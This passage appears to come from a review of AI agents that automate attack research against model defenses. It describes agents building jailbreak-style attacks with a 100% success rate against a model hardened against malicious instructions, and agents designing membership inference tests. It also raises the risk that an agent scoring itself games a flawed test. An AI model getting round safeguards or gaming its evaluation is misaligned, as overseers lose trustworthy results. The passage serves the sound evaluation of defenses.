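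The agents in *Claudini* (2026) came closer to designing an attack. They received a library of more than 30 attacks on language models and a script that scored new ones, then wrote and tested their own versions. The best had a 100% success rate against a model trained to resist malicious instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) reports that agents designed better tests of whether an example was in a model's training data.

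Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. Combining and tuning may also be enough against many iterative defenses, since Croce and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues relied on existing tools too. However, none of these 2026 studies tests an iterative image defense, and language-model attacks search over words instead of following a pixel gradient through a long loop.

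Human experts may still find attacks that agents miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people routinely broke language-model defenses that automated attacks had failed to break. For image defenses, it says the most effective approach is for a person to write and run attack code, work that agents are now taking over.

*Claudini* proposes automated attack research as the minimum standard for testing a defense. The evaluator can easily verify an agent's success by running the original defense on the saved images, with fresh random numbers if the defense needs them, and checking that every pixel is within the budget. The agent shouldn't score itself, because it could raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of breaking the defense. If the agent fails, the evaluator still has to check the agent's gradients.
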